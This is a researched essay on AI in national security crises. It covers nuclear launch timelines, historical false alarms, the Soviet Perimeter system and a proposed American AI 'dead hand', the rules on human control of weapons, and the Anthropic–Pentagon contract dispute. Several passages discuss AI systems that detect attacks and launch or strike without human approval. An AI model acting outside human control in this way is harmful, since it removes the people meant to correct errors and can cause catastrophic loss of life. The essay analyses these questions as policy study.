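Faster tools could still make deliberation slower. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, explored this possibility. The organizers asked experts on technology and on the region how the spread of advanced AI would affect the American response to an invented crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. The questions covered speed, misperception, groupthink (a group's tendency to converge on one view without testing it) and rivalry between agencies.

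The experts' first reason for expecting delay was that AI produces more material to check. When the organisers offered them an imaginary assistant that proposed military courses of action and explained the likely consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room. They had to decide how far to trust the assistant before they could use its advice.

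Forged video was another source of delay in the scenario, which included a false recording of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to find out whether it was real, because a video on social media comes without a reliable record of who made it. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy's advisers could accept the U-2 photographs within minutes because American aircraft had taken them and American analysts had interpreted them. While officials checked the video, members of Congress might demand a tougher response, and even proof of the forgery might come too late to calm the public.

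The organisers also supposed American intelligence had learned that China had put an AI system deep into its decision loop and removed people from it. A government might do this openly to show that it would not back down, since its leaders could no longer stop the system. In this scenario, the experts found it hard to interpret anything China did. An aggressive move could be a decision by Beijing, a deliberate feature of the software or a malfunction, and each would call for a different response. Signals also become less useful, because the sender cannot tell whether a person will read them.

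That kind of doubt may slow the discussion and still lead to a harsher decision. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved.

The workshop was a discussion among experts, and Chivvis and Kavanagh do not claim to have measured anything. They don't say how many people took part or how long they talked, and nobody ran the same crisis without AI for comparison. No later exercise appears to have timed leaders' deliberations with and without such an assistant. A fair test would give two groups the same crisis and deadline, one with the assistant and one without, and record how long each took and how many options it seriously considered.

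Some of the delay might also disappear with practice. The experts were considering an imaginary system for the first time, and a president's advisers who had used a real one for years would ask fewer questions about it. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend such training because it would show users where a tool fails. But familiarity can also produce too much trust, and AI would then speed up the meeting by cutting debate short. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that people might hesitate to contradict it, especially when time is short.

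Whether AI slows a leaders' meeting may therefore depend mostly on how much the participants trust the system. Trust may also differ between agencies. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the richest agencies, probably the Defense Department above all, to build the best systems and gain influence through them. If the State Department suspected that the Defense Department's software favoured military options, it would have good reason to ask for more time.

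Practice at home would do much less about forged video or doubts over who is deciding in Beijing, because those delays depend on the other side. Trump and Xi took a small step on the second problem when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that they agreed on human involvement in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control without mentioning limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report.

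Even with a firm promise, an American president would not know who had ordered a particular ship to open fire. Kennedy had the same difficulty without any AI. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Several of Kennedy's advisers thought Moscow had escalated deliberately, but Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Khrushchev's approval. The ExComm had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the missile site responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy decided to wait, and Khrushchev gave way the next morning.

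## The nuclear launch decision, minute by minute

Kennedy could wait in October 1962 because no missile was on its way to the United States. Once a missile is on its way, its flight time limits how long a president can wait. A missile from a Russian silo needs about 30 minutes to reach American territory, and one from a submarine near the coast needs about 15, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before he became a leading critic of American launch procedures.

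The president may ask advisers for their views before ordering a nuclear launch, but does not need the agreement of the cabinet, the defence secretary or anyone else. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a National Security Council paper of 1948.

### Thirty minutes from Russia

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out what would happen in each minute. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missiles' rocket motors. Warning crews then report how confident they are that North America is under threat. These crews work at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. If their confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect senior advisers by telephone or video. STRATCOM's commander describes the threat and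 the response options.

While the president thinks, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight. The president then chooses an option and reads out a code to prove their identity. Officers in the Pentagon's war room turn the choice into a coded order, shorter than a tweet. The missile crews check the order against codes in their safes before they fire.

| Step | Minutes after launch | How long it takes | Who does it |
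|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0 to 1 | About 1 minute | Machines |
| Crews assess the warning | 1 to 4 | Up to 3 minutes | People, with software |
| Officers notify the president and set up the call | 4 to 9 | Up to 5 minutes | People |
| STRATCOM's commander gives the briefing | 9 to 10 | 30 seconds to 1 minute | People |
| Radars confirm the attack | 10 to 15 | Overlaps with the next step | Machines and crews |
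| The president deliberates | 10 to 17 | 2 to 10 minutes | People |
| The president chooses and proves their identity | 17 to 17.5 | Up to 30 seconds | People |
| The war room sends the order | 18 to 20 | 1 to 2 minutes | People, with software |
| Crews check the order and launch | 20 to 22 | 1 to 2 minutes | People |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 | 5 minutes | Machines |
| Russian warheads land | 27 to 30 | | |

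The second column follows Blair's timeline, and the third also includes other estimates. People take part in every step between the first satellite signal and the launch, and these steps take up 21 of the first 22 minutes.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ widely. Blair's timeline allows seven minutes, but his 2018 article gives "six minutes or less" for some situations, and The Japan Times (2017) reported his upper limit as ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. How long the missiles would take to launch is also uncertain. In 2018 Blair wrote that up to 400 silo missiles could be in the air within five minutes of the president's order, but in his timeline a year later the last one leaves after nine and a half minutes.

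These sources are also less independent than they look. The Congressional Research Service (2024) also relies on Blair for how long it takes to carry out an order. The real procedures are secret. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), an official study required by Congress, drew on interviews with 33 specialists, including retired heads of STRATCOM. Its unclassified text gives no figure more precise than "a limited number of minutes".

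The human steps can also fail. Blair writes that in exercises and real alerts, key advisers often did not join the call in time, and sometimes none did, leaving the president alone with STRATCOM's commander. The president can prove their identity in seconds if the card with the codes is at hand, but after a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card. The FBI later recovered it from the rubbish.

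### Fifteen minutes from a submarine

In Blair's timeline, the steps before the first launch take 15 minutes, not counting the president's seven minutes to decide. So even if the president chose an option instantly, a missile from a nearby submarine would land just as the first American silo missile took off. If the briefing, the order and the crews' checks also took the shortest times in the table, the first missile would leave two and a half minutes sooner, but about half of the silo missiles would still be in the ground at minute 15.

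Because the silos lie far inland, submarines in a large attack would probably strike Washington first, while land-based missiles were still on their way to the silos. The president would hear the briefing at minute 10 and have less than five minutes to decide, leave the city, or try to do both. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the leadership the most worrying case for decision time. They expect a few extra minutes of warning to help more in this case than in any other, since a president who is likely to survive has less reason to order a strike at once.

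Some weapons may leave even less time. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast to go undetected for their whole flight. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that fast manoeuvring weapons such as Russia's Avangard glider are harder to track and would greatly reduce the time to decide. Software might find a faint trace of such a weapon in radar data, but only if a sensor picked up the signal.

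### What three saved minutes can buy

In an ordinary decision process, faster software shortens the total time. In a nuclear launch decision, the flight time of the attacker's missiles fixes the time available, so time that AI saves in one step can be used in another. If AI cut three minutes from the assessment, the president's briefing would end at minute 7 instead of minute 10, and the president could use those three minutes to think for longer or could launch earlier.

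| Event | Without the saving | Longer deliberation | Earlier launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing ends | Minute 10 | Minute 7 | Minute 7 |
| Radars confirm the attack | 10 to 15 | 10 to 15 | 10 to 15 |
| The president chooses | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| First silo missile leaves | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| Last silo missile leaves | 27 | 27 | 24 |

With longer deliberation, the president has ten minutes to decide instead of seven. With an earlier launch, the president still has seven minutes, and the last missile leaves three to six minutes before the Russian warheads land, instead of zero to three.

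Neither use lets the radars detect the missiles sooner, since that depends on where the missiles are. The three extra minutes for deliberation therefore all come before radar, the second kind of sensor, can confirm the attack. They would still be useful for getting the defence secretary on the line. With the earlier launch, the president chooses at minute 14, possibly before any radar has confirmed the attack.

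Saving three minutes would also be difficult. The crews' first assessment takes only three minutes, so cutting it entirely would remove their judgement. Better detection would help little, because satellites already detect a launch within about a minute. Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection would gain only "seconds or minutes". The five minutes spent notifying the president and connecting advisers look more promising, since placing a dozen calls requires little judgement.

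Checking the software may also use up the time it saves. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that the stakes would force people to verify every report of an attack, and that this is slow when nobody can see how the software reached its answer. If a program finishes a three-minute assessment in ten seconds and the crews then spend three minutes checking it, the president gets the briefing ten seconds later than before. The paper does not measure how long such checks take, and software that pointed the crews to the decisive sensor readings might well shorten them.

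AI could save more time in a slower kind of nuclear crisis, in which an enemy uses one or a few nuclear weapons in a regional war and the president has hours or days to respond. Chambers and colleagues think this kind of crisis is also more likely. According to Blair, forces can carry out a ready-made option within minutes, but a new one takes hours to days to prepare. Planning software could shorten that preparation, so the president would not have to settle for a ready-made option that fits the situation badly.

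### Launch under attack

Blair's timeline is rushed because the United States keeps the option to fire its silo missiles after an enemy has launched but before the warheads arrive. This is usually called *launch under attack*, though some writers call it launch on warning. Silos cannot move, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them.

Other nuclear forces create much less pressure. Bombers can leave their bases if the warning comes early enough, and no enemy can reliably find a missile submarine at sea. According to Blair, two submarines in the Pacific are typically ready to launch, with about 200 warheads between them. The roughly 400 silo missiles carry one warhead each. Even if an attack destroyed every silo, the United States could strike back with those two submarines alone. The president could therefore wait until explosions proved that the attack was real, and waiting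 would do no harm if the warning turned out to be false.

Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* notes that current policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. Blair doubts that practice follows policy. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Butler was describing the Cold War, but Blair reports that later exercises still put the president under this pressure.

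Blair wants to abolish both the silo missiles and the option to launch under attack. Chambers and colleagues would keep both. They argue that an enemy is less likely to attack if it cannot be sure of hitting the missiles on the ground, and that a massive American launch is extremely unlikely when there is no threat. Their case depends on a very frightened president remembering, within minutes, that waiting is allowed. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford 2010) traces the same division through the disputes that followed the Cold War.

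Dumbacher describes a compromise, "decide under attack", in which the president would choose a response at once but order the forces to carry it out at a later hour, leaving time to cancel if no warheads landed. She expects the military to resist, because a delayed response might weaken deterrence and worry allies.

Both sides of the dispute want a command system that can survive an attack, because a hidden submarine is useless if a launch order cannot reach it. A president who trusts that system can wait hours or days before deciding, so the few minutes AI might save in assessment are a small gain by comparison.

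### Three false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none of them had detected a launch. It took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him on board. A test scenario that simulated a Soviet attack had got into the live warning system.

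In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, then in charge of the bombers and silo missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and did not match those at other command centres, and the sensors again showed no missiles. They dismissed the warning within minutes. The cause was a faulty computer chip, which had put twos into messages that should have contained only zeros.

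Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Blair about a night-time call that reported 220 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when a third call ended the alarm. Blair dates this to 1979 but blames a computer chip that, according to Chambers and colleagues, failed in 1980. The night-time hour and the repeated 2s in the missile counts also fit 1980 better.

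The Soviet alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983, at a bunker south of Moscow. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and staff who checked the satellite's images could not see a rocket plume. After about five minutes he reported a malfunction, though he later said that he had never been certain. He then had to wait for the radars to show whether he was right. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

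### What the false alarms prove

Many writers treat these cases as proof that a machine cannot replace human judgement. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, cites the alarms of 1979 and 1983 and Russia's alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 as evidence of people's "irreplaceable role" in preventing catastrophe.

Three successes are weak evidence of reliability even when nobody has selected them. If people failed at random in 63 per cent of such alarms, they would still get three in a row right about one time in twenty. These three also come from a history in which every alarm ended well, and if one had led to a nuclear war, few historians would be left to record it.

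How people reached the right answer matters more than how often they did. In 1979 and 1980, they compared the warnings on their screens with the sensor data, and a program could do the same. Petrov asked whether the attack made sense, which is harder to automate. But his reasoning could have failed, because a real attack on the Soviet leadership might have begun with a handful of missiles. His role was also narrower than popular accounts suggest. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation too.

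People can also create the danger. Chambers and colleagues class the 1979 alarm as human error, and Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one. The alarms better support a more limited claim, that people need a few minutes and a second source of information before they act on a warning. An automatic response to the first warning would not have allowed time to check a second source.

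Staff screening of warnings may be weaker now. Chambers and colleagues note that staff identified every past false warning before it came to a presidential decision. Blair agrees about the Cold War, but writes that the growing number of missile tests in Asia has since led officers to notify presidents of ambiguous threats several times.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could give an order, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. Its main component is a rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. As the rocket flies over the country, it broadcasts launch orders to the missiles below. The United States had a similar rocket, which Cortino and Murphy date to 1961.

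Perimeter is unusual in how its command rockets get the order to launch. The best-known description comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems. In his account, the leaders first had to activate Perimeter during a crisis. The system then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation, and checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets.

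Accounts differ on whether those officers really had a choice. The American journalist David Hoffman, who drew on Yarynich for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), reports that the designers considered a fully automatic version and that the leadership rejected it. Other accounts describe a system that could fire without anyone's approval. Russia has not published the design, though the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. Even in Yarynich's version, the officers would have had prior authorisation, signs of nuclear explosions and no superior to consult, so their approval might have been close to automatic.

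Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Submarines relieve the pressure on an American president in the same way. Perimeter required explosions, so a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds would not have triggered it. An accident or a terrorist bomb that also cut communications would be harder to distinguish from an attack.

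### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact, and that a president might eventually be unable to respond. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, based on choices leaders had made in advance.

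The 15-minute case is the best support for this argument, because the normal procedure barely fits into 15 minutes. But Perimeter, as Yarynich describes it, waits for explosions, whereas the proposed system would have to be ready to act on the warning itself to respond within a shorter warning time. It would therefore depend on the kind of signal that was wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

Luke O'Brien replied on the same website in September 2019 that the United States should not pursue a dead hand. That month Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that he strongly favoured AI across the department except in nuclear command and control. The submarines also weaken the case for a dead hand, because if they survive and can receive orders, the United States can retaliate after a surprise attack without a machine that fires within minutes. Someone would still have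 to give the order if Washington were destroyed. The law of presidential succession and the airborne command posts exist for that purpose, although finding a successor might take some time.

Lowther and McGiffin still support the idea. *Sole Authority and Nuclear Launch Decisions*, a podcast episode from the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, recommends a later article titled "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

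### AI in warning and nuclear command

American policy keeps the launch decision with people, and current plans for AI concern the steps before it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, as saying the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Dumbacher writes that most of the current modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital, and that AI is most likely to appear in planning, early warning and combining intelligence.

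Training an early-warning model is difficult because there is no data from a real nuclear missile attack on the United States. Developers would have to use data from tests and simulations, and so would anyone measuring the model's accuracy.

Even very accurate software might not make an attack warning trustworthy. Blair notes that warning crews have to examine missile launches and similar events every day. Suppose software judges one event a day and wrongly reports an attack once in 10,000 cases. It would raise a false alarm about every 27 years. Since the missile age began, the United States would have had about two false alarms from this system and no real attack, so a president would have had good reason to think its first warning was wrong.

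The present safeguard, a rule called *dual phenomenology*, requires evidence from two independent sources before the warning system reports an attack. The sources must work on different physical principles, as infrared satellites and radar do. If each were wrong on one day in 10,000 and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on the same day about once in 270,000 years.

AI could weaken this protection if a single program merged the two streams, because one mistake could then affect both. The 1979 and 1980 faults were in computers that processed and relayed the warnings, and officers found them by checking the sensors. Using separate software for each type of sensor and keeping the raw readings available to the crews would preserve that check, but the crews would need time to compare the two answers.

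An attacker might also use AI, which Cortino and Murphy warn could disrupt orders or sensor data, causing confusion and slowing the response. This could cut the president's time to decide even if the missiles were detected. If false data made the crews doubt a genuine warning for another three minutes, the president would have four minutes instead of seven.

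## What the rules on human control require

Some human steps in decision-making exist because a rule requires them. The United States has a directive on autonomous weapons and several policies on nuclear weapons, and diplomats in Geneva have discussed an international rule for more than a decade. Nearly all of these texts include a commitment to some form of human control. This can mean a person must approve each strike, or only that a person had some say in how the weapon would behave. How a rule affects speed depends on which step needs a person and whether that person must have a minimum amount of time or knowledge.

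### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The latest known published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the whole department, including the armed services, but no one outside it.

The directive's main rule is that the services must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, and then release a weapon that attacks without further approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this phrase from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) without making it clearer. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a gun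 that defends a ship and a drone that hunts vehicles near a town require different amounts of judgement, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide how much is enough.

Allies use similar wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, finds three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Britain's is "context-appropriate human involvement", which is no easier to measure.

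Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if a person selects the target. The target can be a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type, such as any tank of a certain model. A missile fired at one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to search a valley for any tank of that model is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with a human in the loop, and operator-supervised autonomous weapons with a human on the loop. An operator must be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive sets no minimum time that the operator must have to do so.

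It sets stricter requirements for operators' understanding of the weapon. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, operators must be able to see the system's status, and the services must teach them what the weapon can and cannot do. It leaves how much they must know about the target to the law of war, which requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target. What is feasible depends partly on how much time they have.

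One provision can add a human step in the middle of an attack. A weapon must complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

### A slow review before the war

The directive's slowest human step comes long before a crisis. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins. Before the weapon enters service, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They check the design, testing, training and legal review. After that, the directive does not require their approval for each use.

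Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as those systems fire at objects and not at people. The exemption for defensive systems covers the cases where speed matters most. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

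The review may still keep people in the loop indirectly. A company that wants to sell a drone quickly has a reason to leave target selection to an operator, because the drone then avoids two rounds of senior approval. Nobody seems to have measured how strong that incentive is. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

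The directive excludes cyber operations, where the case for letting machines act alone is strongest. It also excludes systems that are not weapons. These appear to include software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, so the directive would have had little bearing on the checks that failed at Minab.

The defence secretary or the deputy can change the directive without a vote in Congress. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, the secretary has to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would also legally require notice of waivers. Notice lets Congress object but does not by itself stop a change.

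### The order to rewrite it

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it could have approved one without announcing it.

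The memorandum gives some idea of what the president wanted. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", and mentions human oversight only to complain that competitors neglect it. It also calls for controllable systems, meaning ones that someone can monitor and correct when necessary. A human on the loop would meet that definition.

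Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

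According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence act for fiscal 2027. The draft would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". If Congress enacted this, the Pentagon could no longer drop the human-judgment wording on its own, but it would still interpret "appropriate".

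US military doctrine already anticipates less human control over AI. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting manual in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual describes current practice as a human in the loop, but foresees a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, while warning of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That account of current practice is compatible with the manual's forecast, but the forecast shows that military planners don't treat current practice as permanent.

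The Pentagon is also creating a command to field such weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes it as a response to an acquisition system too slow for the technology. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by October 2027. The command would not change the directive's requirements, but it would probably increase the number of weapons that officials have to review.

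### The nuclear commitments

Nuclear policy is more explicit about which steps require a person. In the Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This covers the war room and missile crews, who execute the decision, and the warning centre, which informs it. On a strict reading, software could not report an attack to the president until a person had approved the report.

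The review does not list the critical actions, though, so it is unclear whether a program that sorts thousands of satellite detections and shows an officer the worrying ones is performing one. The review is also a policy document, which a later administration can replace without Congress's approval. Britain and France made a similar promise with the United States in 2022, and each country could withdraw from that too.

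The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 is harder to change because Congress passed it. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. This is narrower than the posture review because it covers the steps after the president decides, but not the analysis beforehand. In Blair's timeline, sending and checking the order takes two to four minutes. Software could do most of that work and leave a crew only to turn the keys, which would still be a positive human action. The section sets no penalty or minimum time.

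President Biden and President Xi went less far when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which China had never before done in a statement with the United States. The statement covers the most important step but leaves out warning and analysis. It also doesn't settle whether a leader who switches on a system like Perimeter, and is dead when it fires, has controlled the decision. Neither side can inspect the other's command system to check compliance, and either can abandon the statement at will. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen two years later seems to extend to major military actions in general, but it rests on spoken accounts of the talks.

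In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which called for human control over them. More than 110 states voted in favour, while the United States and Russia voted against. They may have opposed it only because they did not want the Assembly's advice on how to run their forces. Their opposition does not show that they favour automatic launch, and the American promises remained in place. Such resolutions are recommendations, so nuclear-armed states can ignore them.

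### The talks in Geneva

In December 2024 the Assembly also backed further talks on autonomous weapons in general, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against and China abstained. The United States voted in favour, but voted against a similar resolution a year later.

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members include the United States, China and Russia. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. In 2019 the members adopted 11 guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles are not binding, and the person responsible can be a commander who never saw the target.

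In 2023 the members gave the group the more definite task of drafting elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group's working draft includes the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That goes further than the American directive because it adds control to judgement, but it would still leave states to argue about what each context requires. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations.

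Diplomats scheduled the convention's Seventh Review Conference for 16 to 20 November 2026, to consider the group's work and what should follow. A decision there to negotiate a treaty would change nothing for commanders until states had agreed on a text and ratified it. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty have therefore considered moving the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. That could produce a treaty sooner, but probably without the countries that have the most advanced weapons.

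### What China and Russia have published

China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese paper narrowed what such a ban would cover. To count as unacceptable, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without any human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that operators could stop would not meet all five conditions. China could therefore support the ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons that worry other governments.

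Russia opposes a new treaty and argues that existing law is enough. It accepts the principle of human control but wants each state to choose the form. The word "appropriate" in the American directive allows similar flexibility, but the directive also names the officials who must review a weapon. Neither China nor Russia appears to have published a comparable procedure, so outsiders can't tell who would have to approve a Chinese or Russian autonomous weapon, or when. Russia also does not appear to have made a promise about nuclear weapons like the one Xi made in Peru.

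### The memorandum of 9 January

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 did not repeal any rule on human control, but it changed how officials should treat delay. It argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than deploying AI that does not fully behave as intended. It told the department to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). It also set up a board that could waive requirements not based on statute, and ordered that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use".

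Delaying AI systems for testing can be dangerous. If an enemy fields a better air-defence system two years earlier, American crews may die while officials complete their tests. But whether delay is worse than the risk of error depends on what the AI does. A faulty tool for scheduling maintenance wastes money, while a faulty tool for identifying targets can kill people, which may do more harm than waiting a few months.

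A report from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, gives some idea of how well teams follow the softer rules under this pressure. The office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool, about the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, issued in 2021. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow them, KJZZ reports. However, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The ten projects are a small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300 such projects, and some were at an early stage.

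The tenets are guidance in a memo, so a team that ignores them does not break a formal instruction. The office responsible for helping teams follow them is also short of staff, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside Maven, sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label the company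 a supply chain risk, a designation meant for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually be needed for defence. The company had offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable. Its objection covered only a small part of what the military did with Claude.

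The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that the law and its own policies already governed such matters. It objected to a private supplier deciding what the armed forces could do. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to negotiate terms of use. According to The Washington Post, an official said Amodei had suggested that the Pentagon could call the company during a missile attack to work something out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to missile defence. If the official was right, the contract would have added a phone call to a decision that must be made within minutes.

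In practice, the Pentagon's assurance and Anthropic's limit differed in who could change them. "Any lawful use" can include a fully autonomous weapon, because no American law bans such weapons and the directive allows them after review. The Pentagon's assurance therefore depended on policies it could rewrite, and within four months the president had ordered it to rewrite the main one. Anthropic's limit would have lasted as long as the contract, but it applied only to one company's model, and the Pentagon could buy another. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the dispute came to a head. It said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force, which is easier to satisfy than a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

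In June the president's memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Companies must not be able to block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, and agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum is a little narrower, since it requires a repeated "pattern of conduct" and lets agencies grant exceptions for up to a year.

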